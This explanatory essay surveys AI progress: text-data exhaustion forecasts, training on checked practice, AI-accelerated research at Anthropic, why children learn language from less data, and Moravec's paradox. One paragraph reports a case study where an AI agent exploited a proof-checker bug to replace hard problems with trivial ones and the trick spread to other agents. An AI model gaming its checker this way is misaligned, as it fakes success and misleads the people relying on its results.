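In its latest estimate, from June 2024, the research institute Epoch AI put the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is at least ten times the figure LeCun uses, partly because it allows for training on the same text several times. Epoch AI gave an 80% probability that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central date if they balance model size against data.

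Developers often don't keep to that balance. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so it can be worth training one on more text than the formula recommends. If developers used five times the balanced amount, the text would run out in 2027, and with a hundred times it would have run out in 2025.

These dates have moved before. In 2022 Epoch AI expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. It then raised its estimate of the stock because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and models could train on the same text several times without much harm.

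Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Epoch AI calculated that training larger models on the same text could still bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computation before levelling off. Beyond 2030, it expects progress to depend on new methods, such as synthetic (machine-generated) data, other kinds of data, and ways of learning more from each example. It expects these methods to succeed because developers will spend more on them as text becomes scarce. This is a forecast about research and does not follow from the scaling law.

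### Practice as a source of data

Models can already learn from solutions that nobody wrote down, provided a program can check them. Developers supply the problems and the checker, and the model generates the solutions. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem once in 50 attempts. In 200 attempts, it has about a 98% chance of getting at least one right. The checker picks out the correct attempts, and training then makes the model more likely to take similar steps. Before long the model may succeed once in ten attempts and can move on to harder problems. If the model never succeeds, there are no correct attempts to learn from, so developers have to begin with problems it can sometimes solve.

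A model can also learn from its own more careful work. AlphaZero's network suggested promising moves, and a search through possible continuations usually found a better one. Training then taught the network to suggest that better move immediately, which made the next search stronger. A language model can similarly work through a problem at length, then learn to reach the same answer more directly.

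Genewein and colleagues think this kind of practice, together with simulation and real interaction, may get developers past the shortage of text fairly smoothly, although they do not rule out a slowdown. They report that over the past year, the training stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. Many of these stages are built on synthetic practice tasks.

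Training models on unchecked output from earlier models can make them worse. Suppose one kitchen story in a thousand includes a shattering lid, and a model writes a thousand stories to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes one, which would leave the successor no way to learn that lids shatter. Over several generations, the rare cases disappear first. Developers can reduce the damage by keeping the original data and selecting the new data carefully, though the selection still requires a person or a program that can judge the data.

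Practice works best when answers can be checked quickly and easily, and the check is hard to game. In 2024 Epoch AI found that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. A program can check a proof in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a company's reorganisation was wise, and the answer may never be clear.

Even a mathematical check can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and others, in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems got hard, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Training on that checker's results would have rewarded cheating.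 More practice makes a model better at passing the checker, which matches the intended skill only if the checker has no such flaws.

### Small brains in a big world

Optimists can extend Jonathan Simon's reply to Landgrebe and Smith to every argument that the world is too large for a machine to capture. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and cannot store the whole world either, so people also rely on approximations.

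Chess has far more possible games than anyone could ever examine, so neither Carlsen nor a computer can play it perfectly, but both play it very well. Genewein and colleagues conclude that proofs about perfect solutions help little in predicting what AI will be able to do, since a good approximation may need only a tiny fraction of the computation. Sutton similarly thought that, because the world is endlessly complex, developers should build in only the methods for finding good approximations and let the machine find the approximations.

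This is a good answer to the claim that the world is simply too big for machines. But it doesn't show that machines will find approximations as good as people's, because evolution may have given brains a much better starting point. If that starting point has to fit into the genome, its description can't be very long, because human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. But even a short description can be hard to find, just as a ten-character password can be hard to guess.

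### AI that speeds up AI research

Genewein and colleagues say there is fairly broad agreement that the current approach of pretraining, later training and frozen weights will not produce human-level AI without additions such as continual learning. They expect AI systems to help find those additions, even if the systems are still below human level.

Research in a field usually gets harder as it matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more people takes years. But if a program could do a researcher's work, and effective computation grew tenfold each year, the same budget could run 18 times as many copies after little more than a year. Progress would still have to wait for experiments to finish and chip factories to be built, however many copies were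 running.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several measurements of how much AI contributes to its research. In August 2026 it said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

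METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, followed in November with an outside check, for which it spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and the models did little research entirely on their own.

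Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. Those who used its most capable internal model said AI made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic report on automated research for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was too small.

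Even if the twelvefold figure were right, the company could still be moving only about twice as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes twelve times faster, and the other half to work it doesn't speed up, perhaps waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next. The project then takes ½ + ½ × 1/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI cut the time for the first half to zero, the project would go only twice as fast.

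*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence for the higher figure comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi finds the acceleration convincing but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise an unchanged rate. METR warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

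Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by exactly how much. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

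The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These figures measure use, and a team that spends twice as much on agents does not necessarily make twice as many discoveries.

The main weakness of the argument is that these measurements cover the kind of progress that was already easiest to make. METR relied on Anthropic's own index, which measures tasks with easily checked answers, so scores could rise twice as fast without bringing anyone closer to a machine that learns on the job. Faster programming should still help researchers test more ideas in a year, but somebody has to come up with the right idea. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports on an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions across all the sciences from August and September 2026. Data analysis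 made up a third of the sessions with Claude, more than its share of researchers' working time. Developing ideas and hypotheses made up a smaller share of sessions than the 7.1% of working time it takes. Scientists may prefer to do that part themselves, so the study can't show how good Claude would be at it.

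## Why children learn language from far less data

AI researchers do not yet know how to make a machine learn language from as few words as a child does. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) reports that a child receives 10⁷ to 10⁸ words during early development, while developers often train large language models on 10¹² to 10¹³, which is between ten thousand and a million times as many. If human learning involves something that current training lacks, language is a good place to look for it, because researchers can test children and models on similar sentences.

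Comparing raw word counts is in some ways unfair to the model. A large model uses its trillions of words to learn dozens of languages, as well as subjects such as tax law and chemistry that a four-year-old doesn't know. The child also learns from what she sees and from people who answer her, and evolution had shaped her brain before she heard any words. A fairer comparison would count the words each needs to reach the same skill.

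In other ways the ratio understates the child's achievement. A model receives text already divided into words, while a child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound, often with background noise. Models can also reread their data. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that most models in this research make between three and ten passes. A model trained on "100 million words" may therefore have processed a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. The child may remember some sentences and learn from them again, but nobody has established how much this adds.

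### Models on a child's budget

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Its main grammar test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the cooks taste the soup" and "the cooks tastes the soup". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50% on average.

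Models learn a lot of grammar under these limits. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, though the entries fell short of people on a broader test of language understanding. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 round, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The best English grammar score in that track was 80.75% when *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) appeared in September.

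In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), an ordinary GPT-2 network trained on 100 million English words scored 74.7% on grammar, and a version that learned how to split words into pieces scored 78.2%. On questions about everyday world knowledge, they scored 54% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

These results are weaker evidence about children than the challenge's name suggests. Bazin and colleagues note that transcribed speech made up only 58% of the standard training text in the second round, and that the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no speech addressed to children. Making the text more childlike has had mixed effects on scores. The test is also lenient because it pairs each wrong sentence with a correct one, while a person can tell that "the cooks tastes the soup" is wrong without a comparison.

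Feng and colleagues came closer to a real child's input by using transcripts of videos recorded at home from the viewpoint of children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained a separate model on the speech from each of 20 English-speaking families, and another on the speech from all the families combined. All the transcripts together came to only 2.8 million tokens, roughly what one child might hear in three months to over two years.

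On a grammar test where guessing gives 50%, small GPT-2 models trained on speech from one family averaged 55%, and a model trained on speech from all 20 families reached 67%. Scores on world knowledge stayed at chance. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed by several points, which suggests that some homes provide better training data.

A follow-up makes that less likely for grammar. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained models on exactly 100,000 words from each of 16 children, and repeated this with different samples. Differences in grammar between the children's models were small compared with the differences between samples. Each child's model predicted speech from its own home better than speech from other homes, but about 95% of this advantage came from words missing from its training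 data, which could include another family's names and words for rare objects. A much simpler program that only counts short sequences of words showed nearly the same pattern.

### Sentences children hardly ever hear

Average scores on a grammar test can hide the cases that linguists care about most. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky argued that children's input is too sparse to rule out wrong rules of grammar, so children must have built-in knowledge that rules them out. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

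A child has to learn to turn "the cook who is new can bake" into a question. One rule would move the first helping verb to the front, giving "is the cook who new can bake?" The correct rule moves the helping verb of the main clause, giving "can the cook who is new bake?" Simple questions such as "can the cook bake?" fit both rules. By one count, fewer than one in a thousand sentences addressed to children would let them tell which rule is right.

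In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn such rules from as much language as a child receives. They trained GPT-2-style networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech, after removing every sentence that directly demonstrated the rules. They also trained one network on 100 million words without removing any sentences.

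The four kinds of rule tested included binding rules, which determine which noun a pronoun can refer to. In "the boy said the girl likes herself", for example, "herself" must refer to the girl. Island rules forbid questions such as "who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Another rule forbids shortening "want to" to "wanna" in some questions, such as "who do you wanna laugh?"

| | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | Children in earlier studies |
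|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 57.5% at 4 to 4½, 89.4% at 6 to 6½ |
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 38% below about 4½, 80% from then to 6 |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 55–67% at 3 to 4, 78–93% at 4 to 5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | no comparable figures |

Even at 10 million words, the networks beat chance on all four rules, though only barely on binding. Adding the direct examples back made no consistent difference. Ordinary sentences must therefore contain indirect evidence for these rules, and a learner with no built-in grammar can use it. This considerably weakens Chomsky's argument, whose premise was that the evidence is too poor for such a learner.

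But children seem to learn most of the rules faster. They improve sharply on binding between the ages of four and six, by which time they have heard well under 100 million words. The networks made no progress on questions as the data grew. The trends are comparable, but the percentages are not directly comparable because the children had to act out or produce sentences, while the networks only had to compare two.

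The networks' scores on binding were still rising between 50 and 100 million words, so the table doesn't quite show the "plateau" at about 75% that Yang and colleagues describe. The original GPT-2 is better evidence of a plateau, since it was trained on billions of words (40 gigabytes of web text) and still scored only 77.5%. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test. Language models can therefore learn these rules, but they appear to need far more text than children do.

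### Why later words come more easily

Children also get faster at learning words as they learn. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank (2026) measured this in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, using checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children repeatedly marked the words their children said. The children were 8 to 36 months old and were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

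In his model, the probability that a child says a particular word is

*P* = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)), where θ = ξ + κ log(*t*/18) + a constant.

Here δ is the difficulty of the word, *t* is the child's age in months, ξ sets her ability at 18 months, and κ determines how fast her ability grows. If she learned the same amount from every hour of speech, κ would be 1. Estimates of κ for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

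Suppose an 18-month-old has a 20% chance of saying "spoon". A month later, the chance would be about 21% if κ were 1, but about 31% if κ were 11. A late start cannot explain much of this difference. A child who learned nothing about words before nine months would double her useful experience between 18 and 27 months while her age grew by half, which corresponds to a κ of only about 1.7.

Frank then trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on between half a million and 24 million words of speech to children. For the networks, the equivalent of κ was around 1. Each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the avoidable penalty that remained, regardless of how much the network had already learned. Chinchilla's scaling law describes the same steady improvement.

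Some of the acceleration may come from better control of the mouth rather than from learning from language. Parents reported the words a child said, so the count could rise as she became able to say words she had understood for months. Saying a word is also a different achievement from predicting it, as a network does, although Frank put the two on a common mathematical scale. His result is a statistical fit rather than an experiment on children, but the difference between 1 and 11 is too large to dismiss as a small error in the method.

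### What children might have that models lack

**Innate structure** was Chomsky's explanation. Yang and colleagues tested it by giving networks three kinds of head start before or during training on 10 million words. They trained one network on nested brackets before any English and helped another relate words according to each sentence's grammatical tree. They gave a third a strong initial preference for recent words, which faded during training to imitate a child's growing memory. The tree and the fading preference improved scores on general grammar tests, but no head start helped consistently with the rare constructions. The tree helped with questions and binding, while the brackets and the fading preference together helped with islands.

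Built-in grammar may also be unnecessary if the learner has the right goal. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes networks that learned the wrong rule for questions when trained to convert statements into questions. Networks learned the right rule from the same data when they had a more realistic training objective. However, Yang's networks, which learned by predicting text, stayed near chance on realistic speech.

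If innate grammar were the whole explanation, children's advantage should be much larger for grammar than for words, since nobody inherits words. The acceleration in word learning that Frank describes is evidence against this. The case for innate grammar would be stronger if a single built-in preference brought a network close to children on all four rules, with the same number of words and in several languages.

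**Input from several senses** should help children most with word meanings and knowledge of the world, where models trained on children's transcripts do worst. It is less likely to explain how they learn grammar, since blind children learn to speak without any visual data. Experiments with pictures have so far been disappointing. In the 2025 BabyLM round, the better of two standard networks trained partly on captioned pictures scored 55.8 on language tasks, almost the same as a text-only GPT-2 at 55.4. A study in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* found that models trained with images do worse on language-only tests.

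Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for holding a cup while someone says "cup". Charpentier and colleagues also acknowledge that the design of the picture track may have limited the models' performance. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning model learned to predict the pronunciation of words as well as the text, so some information about sound may be useful. A clearer test would train two identical networks on the same words, one with the video that accompanied them and one without. If the senses explain the gap, video should help the network learn words like "cup" much more than words like "although".

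Through **interaction with caregivers**, a child gets replies to her own attempts to speak. To imitate this, the 2025 challenge let small networks learn from a larger model. The winning network wrote the ends of stories, and the larger model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winning network reached 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below the ordinary GPT-2, and Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as training on text. The teaching method may be at fault, because the larger model could only judge the text, while a parent who hears "more milk" knows what the child wants and can see whether she got it.

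Evidence from children is also mixed. Marisa Casillas and colleagues studied a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico where adults seldom speak directly to small children, and found no sign of delay in the children's first words and first word combinations, so children may learn a lot by overhearing. An experiment could isolate the effect of interaction by having one learner take part in a conversation and giving another a recording of it. Both would receive the same words, so any advantage for the first learner would have to come from getting replies that fit what it had just said.

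A child can **choose what to attend to** without another person's help. Alone in a kitchen, a child can ignore the radio and stare at the kettle. Many BabyLM entrants ordered their training text from simple to complex, but Bazin and colleagues report that this didn't consistently improve their networks. Parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level either, according to research Frank cites.

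Letting the network's own progress decide what it trains on has worked better. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track spent more of its training on words it predicted poorly. It scored 58.3 on the language tasks, compared with 49.1 for GPT-2. But on measures of how closely a model resembles people, such as whether the same words are hard for both, it scored 8.4 and GPT-2 scored 19.8. Focusing on hard words may be a good way to learn even if children don't learn that way. Attention would be the better explanation if children learned more from what they chose to look at than from equally informative things someone else chose for them.

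**Learning how to learn** may most directly explain why children's vocabulary growth accelerates. If a child who knows the word "spoon" is shown a spoon and a whisk and asked for the whisk, she can work out which one to hand over. Each word she knows makes others easier to infer. But her memory and speech processing speed also mature at the same age, so the effects of learning and maturation are hard to separate.

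Children adopted from abroad offer a partial test of how brain maturation affects language learning, because they start a new language when their brains are more mature than an infant's. In 2007 Jesse Snedeker and colleagues studied preschoolers adopted from China into English-speaking families. These children went through the same early stages as infants, speaking in short sentences and using mostly nouns. Maturation therefore can't explain why those stages occur in that order. It could still explain some of the speed at which the adopted children learned, but so could their experience of learning a first language.

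Networks allow a cleaner test because their hardware does not mature. In 2025 Wentao Wang and colleagues trained networks on many different words, each time practicing how to use an unfamiliar word after a few examples. With only as much speech as a child hears, the networks became about as good at this as a large language model trained on orders of magnitude more data. If such a network also needed fewer examples for each later word, that would show that learning how to learn is enough to make word learning accelerate. Of the five explanations, this one has the most direct evidence that a machine does better when researchers add what it lacked.

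### Training once and learning from a few examples

Once trained, large language models can learn from few examples. Given three recipes rewritten in an invented shorthand, a model can often rewrite a fourth the same way. It seems fairer to compare this with an adult learning a new task than with a baby learning to talk, because the adult also relies on years of earlier learning.

Language models develop the ability to learn from context late in training. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing BabyLM models by prompting alone, without further training on each task, but concluded that 100 million words are too few for models to learn robustly from context. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism behind this ability, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next, develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more language than children hear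 before they can do something similar.

Optimists can reply that the difference hardly matters in practice, because developers can train a model once and then copy it, whereas every child has to start again. If 100 million people use a model trained on ten trillion words, it has used 100,000 words of training data per user, which some children hear in a month. Futrell and Mahowald also warn against assuming that current shortcomings in language model research, such as oversized models and too little interaction, are limits in principle.

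Copying a trained model works well when enough text exists and the only problem is how much training is needed to learn from it. Copying doesn't help with skills that few people have recorded. Putting a few examples in the model's context helps with those skills mainly when the new task resembles things the model already knows.

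## Why people misjudge which skills are hard for machines

A toddler who can barely talk can find a spoon in a full drawer and carry it across the kitchen. People don't usually think of this as clever, because almost everyone can do it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that engineers found it fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox. If it holds generally, people who judge a task's difficulty for machines by its difficulty for themselves will often be wrong.

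Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He thought the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement hold the results of a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this account, people find seeing and moving easy because those abilities have evolved for so long, and they find reasoning hard because it is recent, not because it is intrinsically difficult.

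Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, remarked in 1980 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". A cook who adapts a recipe for four people to serve six can explain her arithmetic because she does it step by step, but she can't explain how she recognises a spoon half hidden under a whisk. She just sees it, so the task seems to involve no work.

### Four mistakes about progress

Researchers have been too optimistic about AI since the field began. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Several car makers later promised self-driving cars by 2020. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces such predictions to four fallacies.

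One mistake is to treat any success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Another mistake is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, said that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Melanie Mitchell thinks Ng vastly underestimated how much unconscious work goes into a second of thought.

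Misleading names cause a third mistake. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who call a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understands. Mitchell applies this to the names of tests too. A system that outscores people on a "reading comprehension" test may have learned statistical shortcuts to the answers, but journalists will report that computers read better than people.

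The last fallacy is to think that intelligence is all in the brain, with the body supplying only input and output. Mitchell cites evidence that abstract thought uses brain structures closely tied to sensing and movement, and she doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from emotions and desires. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she presented these ideas, the claim is that the brain is hard to understand apart from its body and surroundings, not that something beyond the brain produces intelligence.

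These fallacies explain why people become overconfident about AI, but a prediction made for a bad reason can still come true. The fallacies can also lead people to underestimate machines. Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest things for machines because people do it without much thought, but ChatGPT appeared the following year. She also said people had wrongly hailed OpenAI's GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. Its successors have since become useful for a wide range of tasks, so GPT-3 was a better first step than a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, though nobody knows how far the approach can go.

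### What the genome has room for

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to turn Moravec's explanation into something that could guide forecasts. He notes that a skill's age alone can't explain how hard it is for machines, since animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have greatly helped an animal survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication meets only the first, because being good at it is little use among others who are bad at it.

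Erdil then asks what evolution could have improved. The human genome's 3 billion letters hold about 750 megabytes. Erdil's figure of 400 megabytes is too low, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing the strength of each one in 8 bits would take 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times what the genome can hold.

Even that leaves out which neurons are connected. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculates in *A critique of pure learning* that identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹). Listing where all 10¹⁴ connections lead would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold.

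Erdil concludes that DNA can specify only the brain's general layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts, so the rest of what an adult brain contains must come from learning during life. He estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the billion seconds a person has lived by the age of about 30. The best AI systems already use more computation than this in training, and far more data. If they learned as efficiently as the brain, they would be superhuman, so the brain must have better methods for at least some skills. He expects the brain's advantage to be greatest in the skills that evolution has selected for longest and most strongly.

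This also suggests why people misjudge difficulty. When evolution has strongly selected for a skill, nearly everyone is good at it. Hardly anyone is ten times better than average at picking up a cup, while some people are ten times more productive than others at mathematics research. Because people differ so little at picking up a cup, they assume it is simple. As a rough guide, Erdil proposes instead that the further the best people are ahead of the typical person after equal training, the sooner machines will do the task.

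Zador had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same calculation, that the genome must contain some behaviours in compressed form. A colt can walk within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. These animals have had too little time to learn the skill, or nobody to learn it from. The genome can encode such behaviours by storing rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to specify a grid of any size.

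In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether such rules can encode a real skill. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller network, standing in for the genome, to generate those weights from a label for each pair of units. The smaller network had 322 times fewer weights, yet the network it generated got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% after full training. With over a thousandfold compression, the generated network still got 79% right.

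A small genome can therefore hold a specific skill if the wiring follows a pattern, which Erdil underrates. But thousandfold compression is still far less than a whole brain would need, and digits are a simple case. In a harder test with colour photographs, the generated weights gave the network a head start but didn't make it learn any faster afterwards. Both views can be partly right, since evolution could have supplied a few ready-made skills as well as a good way of learning the rest.

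If evolution mainly improved the way brains learn, one better training method might help a machine with every physical skill. If it also gave brains many separate skills, engineers may need to replace what evolution extracted from the lives of what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals". In either case, skills that evolved long ago should be harder for machines.

### Erdil's predictions and what followed

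In December 2024 Erdil named four kinds of work that he expected AI to automate, at least partly, before most others:

- abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, where he expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them.

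He did not rank these against one another. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer because their work takes dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists were not in that group because their work, though usually done in person, needs little complex perception or movement.

His predictions have mostly held up in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Researchers at OpenAI increasingly use coding agents, and AI has sped up research at Anthropic, though mostly as an assistant. Plumbers, mechanics and surgeons still do their work largely by hand. His predictions about art and management are harder to judge, because programs could already generate pictures and songs when he wrote, and it is difficult to measure how much chief executives' decisions have improved.

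Driving fits his prediction less well, because it demands constant perception and driverless taxis already carry passengers. But driving takes only a few simple movements, so a robot plumber would be a much clearer counterexample.

The successes are also weaker evidence for the evolutionary theory than they seem. A week before Erdil published his list, OpenAI announced o3, a model whose most striking results were in mathematics and programming. Someone could have put the same two fields at the top by extending that trend, without knowing Moravec's argument. Both fields also have plenty of data and answers that a program can check, which would make them early candidates for automation whatever their evolutionary age. Erdil counts the supply of data as a second influence on the order.

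Recognising objects by sight helps separate the effects of evolution and data on how hard a skill is for machines, because the skill is ancient but examples are abundant. It evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and machines became good at it soon after 2012, once researchers had millions of labelled photographs and fast enough chips. In that case data and computation mattered more than the skill's age.

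### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Computer vision is also one of the main examples in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He observes that people cited vision as proof of the paradox until machines got better at it. The main ideas behind the improvement existed in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers choose to work on and can't be used to predict what will be hard.

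His argument depends on which tasks people consider. Some are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts. Researchers seldom discuss either kind, because the easy tasks are dull and the hard ones look hopeless. They more often discuss tasks that are easy only for people, such as playing football, because these show what machines lack, and tasks that are easy only for machines, such as searching the web, because these are useful.

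Suppose that of 1,000 tasks, 400 are easy for both people and machines, 400 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. Of the 500 tasks that are easy for people, 80% are also easy for machines. But someone who looks only at the 200 tasks on which people and machines differ will find that every task easy for one is hard for the other. The paradox will seem to hold without exception, even though tasks that are easy for one are usually easy for the other.

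Narayanan says nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample. There is no complete list of tasks to sample from, so nobody can show the opposite either, that tasks harder for people are also harder for machines. For paid work, researchers could run a narrower test by drawing tasks at random from descriptions of occupations, recording how long people take to learn each one, and noting when a machine first did it acceptably. Erdil's rule about differences between people would need the same test, since people differ little in how well they play noughts and crosses, yet programmers automated it long ago.

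This criticism refutes the claim that whatever people find hard will be easy for machines, and vice versa. It doesn't refute Minsky's more modest point that a task can feel effortless and still require a great deal of computation, which the example of the toddler's spoon is enough to show.

Narayanan also finds the evolutionary story dubious. When Moravec called reasoning easy, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks. These programs worked in small, closed worlds with complete rules and broke down outside them, where reasoning requires common sense. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill and may depend on abilities that animal brains acquired long before. Language models can solve hard mathematics problems without a toddler's ability to use a spoon, which is some evidence against this, although they learned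 from text written by people who had that ability.

Narayanan thinks AI struggles with legal reasoning because nobody can give it quick and accurate verdicts on millions of arguments, and with medicine because medical knowledge is incomplete. Both limits apply to people too. His theory explains progress in mathematics and programming as well as Erdil's does, because answers in those fields are easy to check. The theories differ more over work that is recent in evolutionary terms but gives poor feedback, such as running a company. Erdil expects AI to bring large gains in such work because people are bad at it, although he thinks data shortages will be severe. Narayanan would expect AI to run into much the same limits as human managers. The evidence so far doesn't show which theory is right.

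### How much computing does a brain do?

Measuring the brain might seem a better guide to difficulty than intuition. An artificial unit in a neural network only multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how many of these units it takes to imitate one biological neuron.

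Three researchers at the research centre ELSC used a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer. They fed it random patterns of input and trained artificial neural networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the simulated neuron would fire. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each fit the simulation well. Given one moment when the neuron fired and one when it didn't, the network assigned a higher probability of firing to the moment when it fired about 99% of the time. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, one neuron is equivalent to about 600 to 900 artificial units.

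Most of this complexity came from one type of receptor, NMDA. Its effect depends on the voltage around it, so inputs that arrive close together on the same branch of the neuron can amplify one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single layer of 128 units was enough to reproduce the neuron's behavior.

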